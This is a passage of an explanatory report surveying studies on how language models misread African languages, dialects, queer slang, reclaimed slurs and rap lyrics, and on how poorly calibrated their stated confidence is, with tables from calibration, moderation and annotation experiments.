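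In the African languages, asking models to state their confidence as a percentage gave worse calibration than using token probabilities, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56 compared with 0.43. In English, both methods scored 0.23. Repeated sampling gave results similar to token probabilities, and taking 40 samples instead of 10 raised AUROC by at most 0.024 in the three models tested.

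From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, so the gap widened. Even the largest of these models was small by the standards of late 2026.

### Harder questions or weaker confidence?

A lower AUROC in an African language doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse at judging its own answers in that language. A high AUROC comes partly from telling easy questions from hard ones, which is difficult if almost every question is hard.

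Lower accuracy in the African languages does not by itself explain the gap in AUROC, and the kind of question matters more. AUROC depends only on how confidence is distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones. When the study randomly discarded correct English answers until accuracy matched, the gap stayed the same.

The study measured the difficulty of each English question by counting how many of up to 5,226 other open models got it wrong. On the hardest tenth of the questions, AUROC in English fell to 0.54, below the 0.60 for all questions in the African languages. The study then limited the English set to its hardest questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, and the 0.22 gap in AUROC nearly disappeared.

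The hardest English questions are a strange standard for this comparison, because models answer many of them confidently and wrongly. A model may miss an easy question in Wolof for another reason, such as not understanding the wording. The result is therefore only weak evidence that models judge their answers equally well in every language once accuracy is the same.

The study therefore also compared the languages on questions of equal English difficulty. It sorted the questions into tenths by difficulty, compared AUROC within each tenth, and averaged the results. The gap was then 0.19, close to the original figure. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how the study scored difficulty and weighted the tenths.

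However, questions that were equally difficult in English were not always equally difficult in the other languages. On the four easiest tenths of the questions, accuracy was 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages. Accuracy on a question in English correlated only weakly (0.35) with accuracy on the same question in those languages. The study concludes that it can't separate weaker confidence from harder questions, and recommends reporting the gap both with and without an adjustment for difficulty.

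Two further results suggest that part of the problem is understanding the question. Machine-translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06, and closed about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty. The raw gap was also about half as large for elementary mathematics, where most answer options are numbers. So when a model has trouble understanding a question, its answers may become less accurate and its confidence less informative.

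A comparison between AAE and SAE might be easier to interpret. Some models' accuracy falls by only a point or two when a question is in AAE rather than SAE, so difficulty would be a less likely explanation for a large drop in AUROC.

### Why recalibration can't raise coverage

The study also measured how many African-language questions a model could answer if it withheld its least confident answers until its error rate on the rest was no higher than in English. On average, it could answer only 7.6% of the AfriMMLU questions (95% interval: 5.1% to 10.4%). The share was highest for Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% for most languages.

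Low accuracy explains part of this shortfall. Out of 100 questions, the seven models got about 35 right in the African languages and 69 right in English, an English error rate of 31%. If a model ranked all 35 right answers above the wrong ones by confidence, it could answer about 51 questions (35 / 0.69) before its error rate exceeded 31%. The study's exact figure is 50.8%. Poor ranking explains the rest of the shortfall, from 50.8% to 7.6%.

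Recalibration seems the obvious remedy. The study used *Platt scaling*, which replaces each confidence p with

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(aL + b)), where L = log(p / (1 − p))

and chooses a and b to fit a set of questions with known answers, keeping a above zero. This reduced ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage on the remaining questions stayed at 7.5%.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and no more than 30% of the answers it keeps may be wrong. Its confidence runs from 95% down to 77%, but only four answers are right:

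| Confidence rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Errors if the model stops here | 0% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% | 50% | 56% | 60% |

1. The model can keep only its top answer, because every larger set has an error rate of at least 40%. Coverage is 10%.
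2. Recalibration lowers all the confidences, perhaps to a range of 55% to 25%, so that their average matches the accuracy of 40%.
3. Because a is positive, p′ always rises with p. If one answer had higher confidence than another before recalibration, it still does afterwards.
4. The top answer is therefore still the top answer, the top two are still the same two, and so on. The operator has to lower the threshold to keep the first answer, but no new threshold can select a different set.
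5. Each set contains the same errors as before, so the largest acceptable set is still one answer. Coverage remains 10%.

A perfect ranking of the same ten answers would put the four right ones first. The model could then keep those four and one wrong answer, for coverage of 50%.

The argument applies to any correction that preserves the order of the answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, correcting the dialect posts separately would move them below the mainstream ones but would not show which of them the model had misread. Identifying the misread posts requires new information, such as a better signal of misunderstanding or a second reader.

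Recalibration still helps people who see the score, since "35% sure" is a much better warning to a Hausa speaker than "80% sure".

The 7.6% figure applies only to fairly small models, seven of the ten from the Qwen series, answering translated multiple-choice questions. It is probably optimistic even for these models, because the study picked each threshold after seeing which answers were right, while an operator would have to set it in advance.

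### Local facts in eleven languages

Larger models have the same problem with local knowledge. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Native speakers of 11 languages, including English, wrote its 1,064 questions from local sources instead of translating English ones. The questions cover history, beliefs, customs, cultural products and expressions, and each has one short answer. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a model usually needs knowledge that is hard to find in English.

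Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 55.1% correctly. Most of the models in the calibration test were still very confident when they were wrong. When they stated more than 90% confidence, they were right only 20% to 50% of the time.

| Model | ECE, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-high | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1 |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 56.8 |
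| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-Next | 68.2 |

GPT-5.2-high has an average gap of 34 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider the model reasonably calibrated, but the gap is small only compared with the other models' gaps.

The way the researchers built the test probably makes overconfidence look worse than it is. They encouraged question writers to try their questions on commercial models first. They also ran each question five times on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and sent questions that the models usually got right for review and possible replacement. Suppose a model is 80% confident on a large pool of questions and gets 80% of them right. If researchers then remove many of the questions it got right, its accuracy on the rest falls while its confidence stays at 80%, so a well-calibrated model appears overconfident. A slang test made up of lines chosen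 because models misread them would have the same flaw.

Gemini's ECE is also hard to reconcile with its accuracy, because it exceeds the model's error rate of 32.1%. That is possible only if Gemini was underconfident on some questions or the calibration test used different answers from the main test.

About 19% of the wrong answers involved a local term or idiom, and 47% misidentified a practice, belief or symbol. The term and idiom errors are the closest to misreading slang, but the calibration results combine all types of question.

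Repeated sampling might have given a better warning than stated confidence. When Chen and colleagues asked models the same question up to 32 times, the models often answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. This disagreement could lower a confidence score based on sampling, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

Searching the web did not reliably fill the gaps either. It raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by 4 to 5 points but left DeepSeek V3.2's score unchanged.

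Of the 21 models, 19 gave a non-committal answer no more than about 10% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 17.8% of questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 38.8%. Between the two versions, wrong answers fell from 34.1% to 21.7%, but right answers also fell, from 48.1% to 39.5%. The extra caution therefore prevented about three wrong answers for every two right ones.

### A well-calibrated result on Indian English

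One experiment on dialect suggests the opposite. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared Jev, a *decision model* that TypeSafe released in September 2026, with 19 language models on 18 tasks. A decision model chooses from a list of labels and returns a probability for each one, without writing any text. One of the tasks was to label the dialect features in 266 items of Indian English.

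They had predicted in a preregistered plan that Jev would be worse calibrated on this dialect than on similar tasks. Instead, it was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.063 compared with a median of 0.157 on the seven other main single-utterance tasks. It was also more accurate when it was more confident. Its accuracy was 71.1% overall and 92.2% on the items where its confidence was at least 90%.

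The language models, which stated their confidence as a number, did much worse on the same task. The table compares their dialect results with their median ECE across the study's 15 main tasks.

| Model | Accuracy on dialect | ECE on dialect | Median ECE, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 71.1% | 0.063 | 0.157 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.6% | 0.265 | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.7% | 0.272 | 0.066 |
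| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.5% | 0.280 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.2% | 0.425 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.9% | 0.435 | 0.233 |

All 19 language models had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) on the dialect task than their own median, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at 0.712. The three Claude models were the best calibrated overall, but their ECE on dialect was about four times their usual level.

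Jev's ECE of 0.063 is about as good as this test could detect, because with 266 items spread over as many as 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of several hundredths by chance. A repeat with other items might give a noticeably different figure.

Jev's advantage may also depend heavily on a single label. A small base model with no training for such decisions was 44.0% accurate, which was higher than most of the language models. Its score was close to zero when all labels counted equally, so it apparently gave nearly every item the same label. When Ibrahim and Zaki gave every label equal weight, Jev's lead over the best language model was small enough to be due to chance.

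Labelling a dialect feature is also different from understanding a sentence. A speaker of Indian English may understand every item without knowing the linguistic terms for its features, and a model could name a feature but still misread what the speaker meant.

Ibrahim and Zaki warn that one task on one dialect can't show that Jev is fair to speakers of other varieties. They add that the test data are public and older than the models, so Jev may have been trained on them. On another task, judging empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev reported at least 90% confidence on 78% of the items, but only 38% of those answers were correct. They recommend checking confidence against a small set of human labels for each new task.

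A low ECE also does not make a model useful. Verdict, a much smaller decision model, got only 1.9% of the items right on the dialect task, but its ECE was just 0.086 because its confidence was similarly low.

### How people respond to confident wording

Overconfidence does the most harm when people act on it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often confident wording came with a wrong answer and how often people trusted that wording. They had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure" in every answer. Speakers of each language rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the Llama answers.

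The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each participant saw difficult geography questions in both languages, with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded answers people relied on | Product |
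|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The product estimates how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when a model sounded certain. For GPT-4o, it was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. For the smaller Llama model, it was much higher, at 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

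These estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions, while the reliance figures come from geography questions. They also apply only to strongly worded answers, which models gave more often in some languages than in others. GPT-4o worded 80% of its Mandarin answers strongly, compared with 42% of its English ones.

In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's answers used weak phrases such as "I think". These hedges may protect users less than their frequency suggests, because hedging is also more common among Japanese speakers, and the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A hedge therefore has to suit its readers as well as reflect the model's confidence. Rathi and colleagues also expect reliance to vary with topic, setting, age and gender, but they tested only widely used languages and no dialects.

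People relied even more on answers with no phrase about certainty than on strongly worded ones. GPT-4's misreading of "It used to be broken controllers" had no such phrase.

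## Queer slang and reclaimed slurs: when the meaning depends on the speaker

In queer slang, a *bear* is a large, hairy gay man, and an outsider can learn that from a glossary. A glossary helps less with a *reclaimed slur*, which members of the group it targets use among themselves without contempt. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) quotes a tweet by a gender-queer author: "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker". The tweet is a wish for company, but the same words from a hostile colleague would be a sarcastic complaint.

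Many posts don't indicate who is speaking, so even an insider who knows both uses of *queer* may be unable to tell which one is meant. A well-calibrated model should not be sure of either reading.

### Defining queer slang

Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, tested language models on the kind of knowledge a glossary can supply. They listed 118 queer terms with definitions and searched a collection of Urban Dictionary entries for sentences that used them. After checking the results by hand, they kept 1,024 sentences covering 77 of the terms, a dataset they call SLANG-Q. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B to define the terms.

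Each model saw a term either alone or in a sentence. The prompt addressed the model either as a general language expert or as an expert in queer internet slang, which makes four conditions. Automatic scores, based on similarity to the reference definitions, differed little between models or conditions, though they tended to be lowest for a term alone with the general prompt. Denitto and Savoldi therefore checked 200 definitions by hand, 50 for each row of this table.

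| Model | Condition | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term alone, general prompt | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | In a sentence, slang prompt | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term alone, general prompt | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | In a sentence, slang prompt | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The better condition adds both a sentence and a prompt saying that the term is queer slang. A model reading someone's message normally gets the sentence without being told this, and Denitto and Savoldi did not check accuracy by hand for that case.

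Some errors on isolated terms are hardly misreadings, because the common meaning is often a sensible guess. Claude defined *fruity* by its ordinary senses and *ace* as great success or skill, missing its use for asexual people. But of the 3,184 sentences that the original search found, 58% used the term in a sense unrelated to queer slang. The general prompt also discouraged models from listing a second meaning unless both meanings were frequent in similar contexts.

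Rare and new terms are a better test of whether a model detects gaps in its own knowledge. The models sometimes labeled a term unknown, sometimes treated it as a misspelling and sometimes invented a definition, as models also do for sayings that don't exist. Llama 4 made up an unrelated meaning for *AFAB*, which stands for "assigned female at birth". Claude connected *enbian* with queer identity but invented a Chinese etymology for it. Denitto and Savoldi do not report how often each of these happened.

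Llama 4's answers also often began with a statement that it could not identify a term, then arrived at a correct or partly correct meaning. A user would probably find that warning helpful, but it lowers the automatic scores because the reference definitions contain no disclaimers. A developer who chose between models on these scores would favour those that give no warning when they are unsure.

The models could often work out a term's meaning from the sentence it appeared in. Neither Claude nor Llama 4 could define *lesbotorium* alone, but both understood it in context. Claude's perfect score may not carry over to newer slang, because it had probably seen many of the sentences in training. In a separate test, it picked out the original wording of 57% to 62% of sampled sentences from among close paraphrases, compared with 11% to 17% for Llama 4.

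SLANG-Q leaves out the hardest uses of slurs. Urban Dictionary has no reliable information about who wrote its examples, so Denitto and Savoldi discarded any sentence that was hostile or truly ambiguous.

### Disagreement among insiders

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that members of a community often disagree about which uses of a slur are acceptable. They collected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here the anti-gay slur). Twenty-one people judged the posts, each working on a slur that their own community has reclaimed. They decided twice whether a moderation system should report a post as hate speech, once assuming that whoever posted it was an insider and once assuming an outsider.

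The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation is this, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

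All of these figures are low. The last one may overstate the disagreement, because alpha can fall to zero even when nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every post.

Some of the disagreement comes from missing context, which insiders can lack too. One annotator read a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. More context could settle that disagreement, but not every one. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, regarding it as belonging more to gay men.

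The annotators came from mailing lists and groups for AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues don't claim they are representative. Even this fairly uniform group disagreed, so a developer can't get a reliable reference reading by asking one insider. For posts that divide a community, it makes more sense to score a model against the spread of answers.

Chance and colleagues did this for Perspective API, Google's widely used tool for scoring abusive text. They compared its "identity attack" score, from 0 to 1, with the share of annotators who would report each post. If 70% would report a post, a score of 0.7 matches. The table shows the average gap between the score and that share.

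| Slur | Gap if the author is an outsider | Gap if the author is an insider |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| F-word | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| B-word | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Perspective processes only the text, so it gives a post the same score whoever wrote it. For the n-word, that score fits an outsider far better than an insider. With only six annotators, some gap is unavoidable. If a community is evenly divided on a post, the share in a random group of six will differ from 0.5 by about 0.16 on average. A gap of 0.14 is therefore small, but one of 0.42 is much too large to be explained by the size of the group.

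Perspective also made mistakes that had nothing to do with who wrote the post. It scored a post about smoking 20 "fags", British slang for cigarettes, 70 points above the percentage of annotators who would report the post if an insider wrote it.

### The audit of moderation models

Perspective is closing, and platforms are turning to language models instead. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight possible replacements on the same 300 posts. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B. The others were the moderation systems Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. All eight are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

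No system agreed reliably with the annotators' majority. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 for the three slurs combined. For the n-word, nearly every value was negative. Annotators considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would be about 59% accurate, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation ever beat that. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but it was designed to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts.

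Chance and Chang used two prompts. The *unsteered* prompt asked whether the slur was "reclaimed" or "derogatory", without defining either word. The *steered* prompt defined both and told the model to assume the author was an insider. GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation scored above 59% only with the steered prompt.

The unsteered test was not quite fair, because its reference labels came from annotators who were asked to suppose that a post's author was an insider, and the unsteered prompt didn't include that assumption. When the same annotators judged the posts without assuming anything about the author, they called the slur derogatory in 58.5% of their answers. "Derogatory" may therefore have been a reasonable reading of the text alone. This can't explain all the disagreement, because agreement was still poor with the steered prompt.

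Steering also had mixed effects. Chance and Chang measured them with the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of posts labelled reclaimed that really were) and recall (the share of reclaimed posts that the model found). F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama and WildLlama. LlamaGuard and WildGuard don't accept this kind of instruction.

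ShieldGemma improved from 0.45 to 0.64 because it gave posts lower scores in general, not because it told reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The model estimates the probability that a post breaks a written policy, and Chance and Chang added a line to that policy allowing reclaimed language. For the n-word, the average probability fell by 0.15 on reclaimed posts and by 0.13 on derogatory ones. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many posts, so lower scores helped, but they also made real abuse easier to miss. As with recalibration in the African languages, lowering all the scores by similar amounts does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

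### What a forced choice hides

The models that answered in words had to choose "reclaimed" or "derogatory" and could not express doubt. Suppose two models read 100 posts containing slurs, 60 of which use the slur in a reclaimed way, and nothing in the text distinguishes these from the other 40. Model A gives "reclaimed" a probability of 60% every time, and model B gives it 99%.

| Model | Confidence | Label on all 100 posts | Accuracy | Kappa | ECE |
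|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Reclaimed | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 99% | Reclaimed | 60% | 0 | 0.39 |

Forcing models to choose a label can make a perfectly calibrated model look identical to a badly overconfident one, or to one that would have asked who wrote the post if allowed. The near-zero kappas in the audit therefore show that the models often chose the wrong label, but not that they were confident in it.

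The two labels also leave no room for other readings. The audit counts an answer of "not reclaimed" as "derogatory", so an annotator who gave that answer for the post about cigarettes would count as calling it derogatory. Majority voting hides doubt as well, since a post that splits six annotators four to two gets the same label as one on which they all agree.

Repeating the question might not have revealed any doubt. Chance and Chang ran each post three times, and Llama, Gemma and WildLlama gave essentially identical explanations each time. A confidence score based on repetition would have been close to 100%, even though these models agreed with insiders little more often than chance. But such uniform output suggests that the models generated text with almost no randomness, in which case repetition reveals little about their confidence.

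A better prompt could ask for two answers, one assuming the author is an insider and one assuming the author is an outsider, as Chance and colleagues asked their annotators to do. If a model's answers differ, it has detected that the reading depends on the author, which is a reason to ask who the author is.

### Telling the model who is speaking

Since the missing fact is often the speaker's identity, one remedy is to supply it. Dorn and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral, all now very old. They took 109 tweets by non-binary users and made versions of each with different slurs. Gender-queer annotators rated 15.5% of these versions harmful if an insider had written them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider had. Part of this difference follows from the study's definition of harm, under which pejorative use of a slur counted only if it came from an outsider.

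The models rated each post in three conditions: alone, with a statement of whether the author was an insider, and with that statement plus four worked examples. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful posts.

| Model | Author | Post alone | Author stated | Author stated, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Insider | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 | Insider | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
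| Mistral | Insider | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | Outsider | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 | Outsider | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | Outsider | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The models score much higher on outsiders' posts than on insiders', largely because most of the outsiders' posts are harmful. A program that flagged every post as harmful would score about 0.90 for outsiders, higher than any of the models, and about 0.27 for insiders.

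On posts by insiders, stating the author's group helped GPT-3.5 but made almost no difference to Llama 2 or Mistral. Adding worked examples helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 considerably, but only 40% of the insider posts that Llama 2 then flagged were harmful, up from 19% when it was given only the post. Dorn and colleagues conclude that telling models the author was an insider lowered F1 by 19.8% on average, which is hard to reconcile with their own results.

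Some posts reveal the author's group. One begins "Not all [slur]s do coding" and later says "some of us". Annotators agreed that 464 of the posts clearly came from insiders, and no model scored above 0.24 on these. The low scores make the models look worse than they were, because very few of these posts were harmful. The published recall figures are consistent with a total of only 15 harmful posts. If that total is right, Llama 2 wrongly flagged about 200 harmless posts when it saw only the text, and about 70 when the prompt also stated the author's group and included examples. The added context prevented most of the false alarms, but the model had not inferred the author's group from "some of us" by itself.

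Knowing which group the author belongs to doesn't always settle the meaning, either. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a classifier that confused reclaimed uses of slurs with sarcastic ones such as "I'm gay and you're a [slur]", where the speaker says he is gay but still uses the slur as an insult.

### Guessing who is speaking

A moderation system is rarely told how an author identifies, but it may have their profile. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, by Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, describes a competition they organised to test whether profiles help. They gathered 4,983 posts containing LGBTQ+ terms in Italian, Spanish and English, and 165 native speakers judged whether the terms were reclaimed. Teams could use the post alone or, in Italian and Spanish, add the author's biography.

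Annotator agreement (alpha) was 0.60 in Italian, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.16 in English, the only language without biographies. Biographies may have helped annotators agree, but the posts and annotators also differed between languages.

*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to predict from each post and biography whether the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, trained a second model on those predictions, and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs. Two other teams used only the post. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) trained a small neural network on numerical representations of the text. *I2C At MultiPRIDE* (Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez) compared a multilingual classifier with fine-tuned language models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives each system's F1 score,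 averaged over reclaimed and other uses.

| System | Information used | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | Post | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Multilingual classifier | Post | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned language models | Post | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Classifier with guessed identity | Post and biography | 0.85 | 0.70 | Not entered |

Guessing the author's identity gave no clear advantage over reading the post alone. The systems compared differ in many other ways, so Tedeschini and Fasulo's own comparison is more informative. Their system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler classifier that also read the biography, and both differences could be due to chance. The explicit guess at identity therefore added no clear benefit, though the biography itself may still help, since both systems read it.

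The system also wrongly labelled as reclaimed an Italian tweet that called its targets a "rainbow" rabble and hoped the coronavirus would clean them up. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that signals about the user may sometimes have outweighed plainly hostile text, though they could not confirm the cause.

All the systems performed poorly in English, where the biographies were missing. The small neural network found only 32% of the reclaimed posts, and only 30% of its "reclaimed" labels were correct.

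### Privacy and stereotyping

Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identities to improve moderation, because it supports surveillance. Tedeschini and Fasulo, who made such predictions, acknowledge the risks of violating privacy and consent and of stereotyping or misclassifying people. They say they used the predictions only to train their model, never treated them as facts about individuals and published no results about particular users.

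That reply covers what they did with the data, but not what a platform would do with the system. A deployed version would still look for signs of each user's sexuality or gender identity without asking. They told DeepSeek it could consider a person's way of writing and anything else it found relevant, which invites stereotypes. No one checked the guesses against what users said about themselves.

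The method also works best for people who are open about their identity. One user with a reclaimed post in the Spanish data identifies themselves in their biography only as an architect in Popayán, Colombia. Users like this would have to come out publicly to be understood, which carries its own risk. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed had lost a Facebook Marketplace account and blamed the word "trans" in their profile.

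When someone asks a chatbot to explain a friend's message, it can simply ask who wrote it, but none of the experiments described here let a model do this. For moderation, Chance and Chang recommend that human reviewers handle posts whose meaning depends on the speaker. A reviewer can read the rest of the thread, but insiders disagree so often that the decision may still depend on which reviewer gets the post.

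## Rap lyrics and the posts of gang-involved young people

Readers often can't interpret a reclaimed slur because they don't know who is speaking, but a rap lyric can mislead an outsider even when the performer is famous. To understand the phrase "Mossberg pump I'm ridin' shotgun", a listener has to know that Mossberg makes pump-action shotguns and that *riding shotgun* means sitting in the front passenger seat, then notice that both senses apply at once.

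A listener who understands the pun still doesn't know whether the rapper has ever held a shotgun. The "I" in a rap song may be the artist, a character or a mix of both, and boasts about guns, money and enemies are a convention of the genre. If the next line mentioned a nickname, the listener would also need to know whether it belonged to a real person, whether that person was a friend or a rival, and whether they were still alive. A model may understand the slang and the AAE grammar but still not recognise a nickname that only one neighbourhood uses.

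### What an excerpt leaves out

The shotgun phrase is an example in *Break it Down for Me* by Sterckx, Naradowsky and colleagues (2017), an early attempt to make programs explain lyrics. The researchers collected 803,720 English annotations from Genius, a website where users explain songs, poems and other texts. They labelled a sample of 2,000 by hand and estimated that only 34.8% were independent of context. In one of these, a user explains that a rapper is ignoring people who want his money, which he calls "cabbage". The other 65.2% relied on background missing from the excerpt. For example, an annotation on a line about a breakup names the singer's former girlfriend.

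Suppose a model sees only the excerpts, and gets every context-independent explanation right and all the others wrong. It would be right about 35% of the time, so if it reported 80% confidence throughout, it would be overconfident by 45 points. To be useful, its confidence would have to be high for the cabbage line and low for the girlfriend's identity, although both excerpts are short and informal.

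The 34.8% figure is only a rough guide to how many lines a model could interpret. It describes the annotations that users chose to write, some of which add trivia. One annotation on a boast by Kendrick Lamar mentions his two classic albums, but a listener can understand the boast without knowing about them. The cabbage annotation, however, counts as context-independent even though a reader has to know the slang. The sample also covers all of Genius, including poetry and news, so the share for rap alone could differ.

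A current model might supply the missing background from memory if it recognises the song. Genius annotations are on the public web, so a model may have seen a famous lyric and its explanation together in training. That would not help it interpret a new track by an unknown teenager, so a test built from famous songs could make a model look much better at interpreting rap than it is.

The 2017 programs were far simpler than today's language models. A small neural network handled the pun well, producing "He is riding shotgun with his shotgun." Another program copied the annotation from the most similar lyric in the collection. When a rapper dreamed of "g's" (large sums of money), it returned an explanation about gangsters in London.

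People had written the copied annotations for other songs, so paid raters found them as fluent as the genuine ones (both averaged 3.93 out of 5). The raters scored the copied annotations lower for added information (2.98 compared with 3.53), but their agreement on this measure was barely better than chance (kappa 0.07). Sterckx and colleagues recommend using raters who know the website and the songs, since outsiders may be unable to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one.

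### Why repeated answers can be wrong

With no expert available, a researcher might ask a model the same question several times and trust the answers that don't change. Smith, Ho and Laux (2026), in *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, tested how stable such answers are. They gave five models lyrics from a collection of 69,130 songs of all genres and asked whether each song's narrator had high self-esteem, had high self-control, sought belonging and sought recognition. They planned three rounds per model and ran most of them between March and May 2025.

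The table shows agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first five rows compare each model's answers with its own answers in other rounds. The last row compares the five models with one another.

| Model | Self-esteem | Self-control | Belonging | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
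| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (two rounds) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Between models | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because they cover different numbers of songs, from 1,454 for Claude to 55,982 for GPT-4o-mini. But on every question, each model was more consistent with itself than the five models were with one another.

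A model's consistency is weak evidence that its reading is right, since a model that has learned only the room sense of *kitchen* will very likely give the same wrong answer every time. Smith and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini with Gemini on 38,394 songs for which each model had given the same set of labels at least twice. The two models agreed closely on self-esteem, with a kappa of 0.82, but kappa for belonging was only 0.34. Kappa, like alpha, can be low when most songs get the same label, which partly explains the figure for belonging. But when two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, even if it gives the same answer every time.

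Agreement between different models is stronger evidence, but they can make the same mistake. Of the 16 possible combinations of labels, all five models chose the same one most often: low self-esteem, low self-control, seeking belonging and not seeking recognition. Smith and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias. The models' choice may also be partly correct, because it matched the majority label on each question in a separate set of 1,572 songs with human-checked labels.

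That set provides an indirect check against human judgement. The researchers trained a small classifier on labels that a language model had repeated. People judged that 14% of the songs expressed a wish for recognition, but the published precision and recall imply that the classifier found such a wish in about 60%. The language model's labels may not be the main cause of the gap, because the classifier apparently trained on a more even mix of songs.

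Neither lyric study measured how confident a model was in its reading of a line. Smith and colleagues' labels also describe the themes of whole songs, so a model could get them right without understanding a particular pun or knowing whom a verse insults.

### Local readers in Chicago

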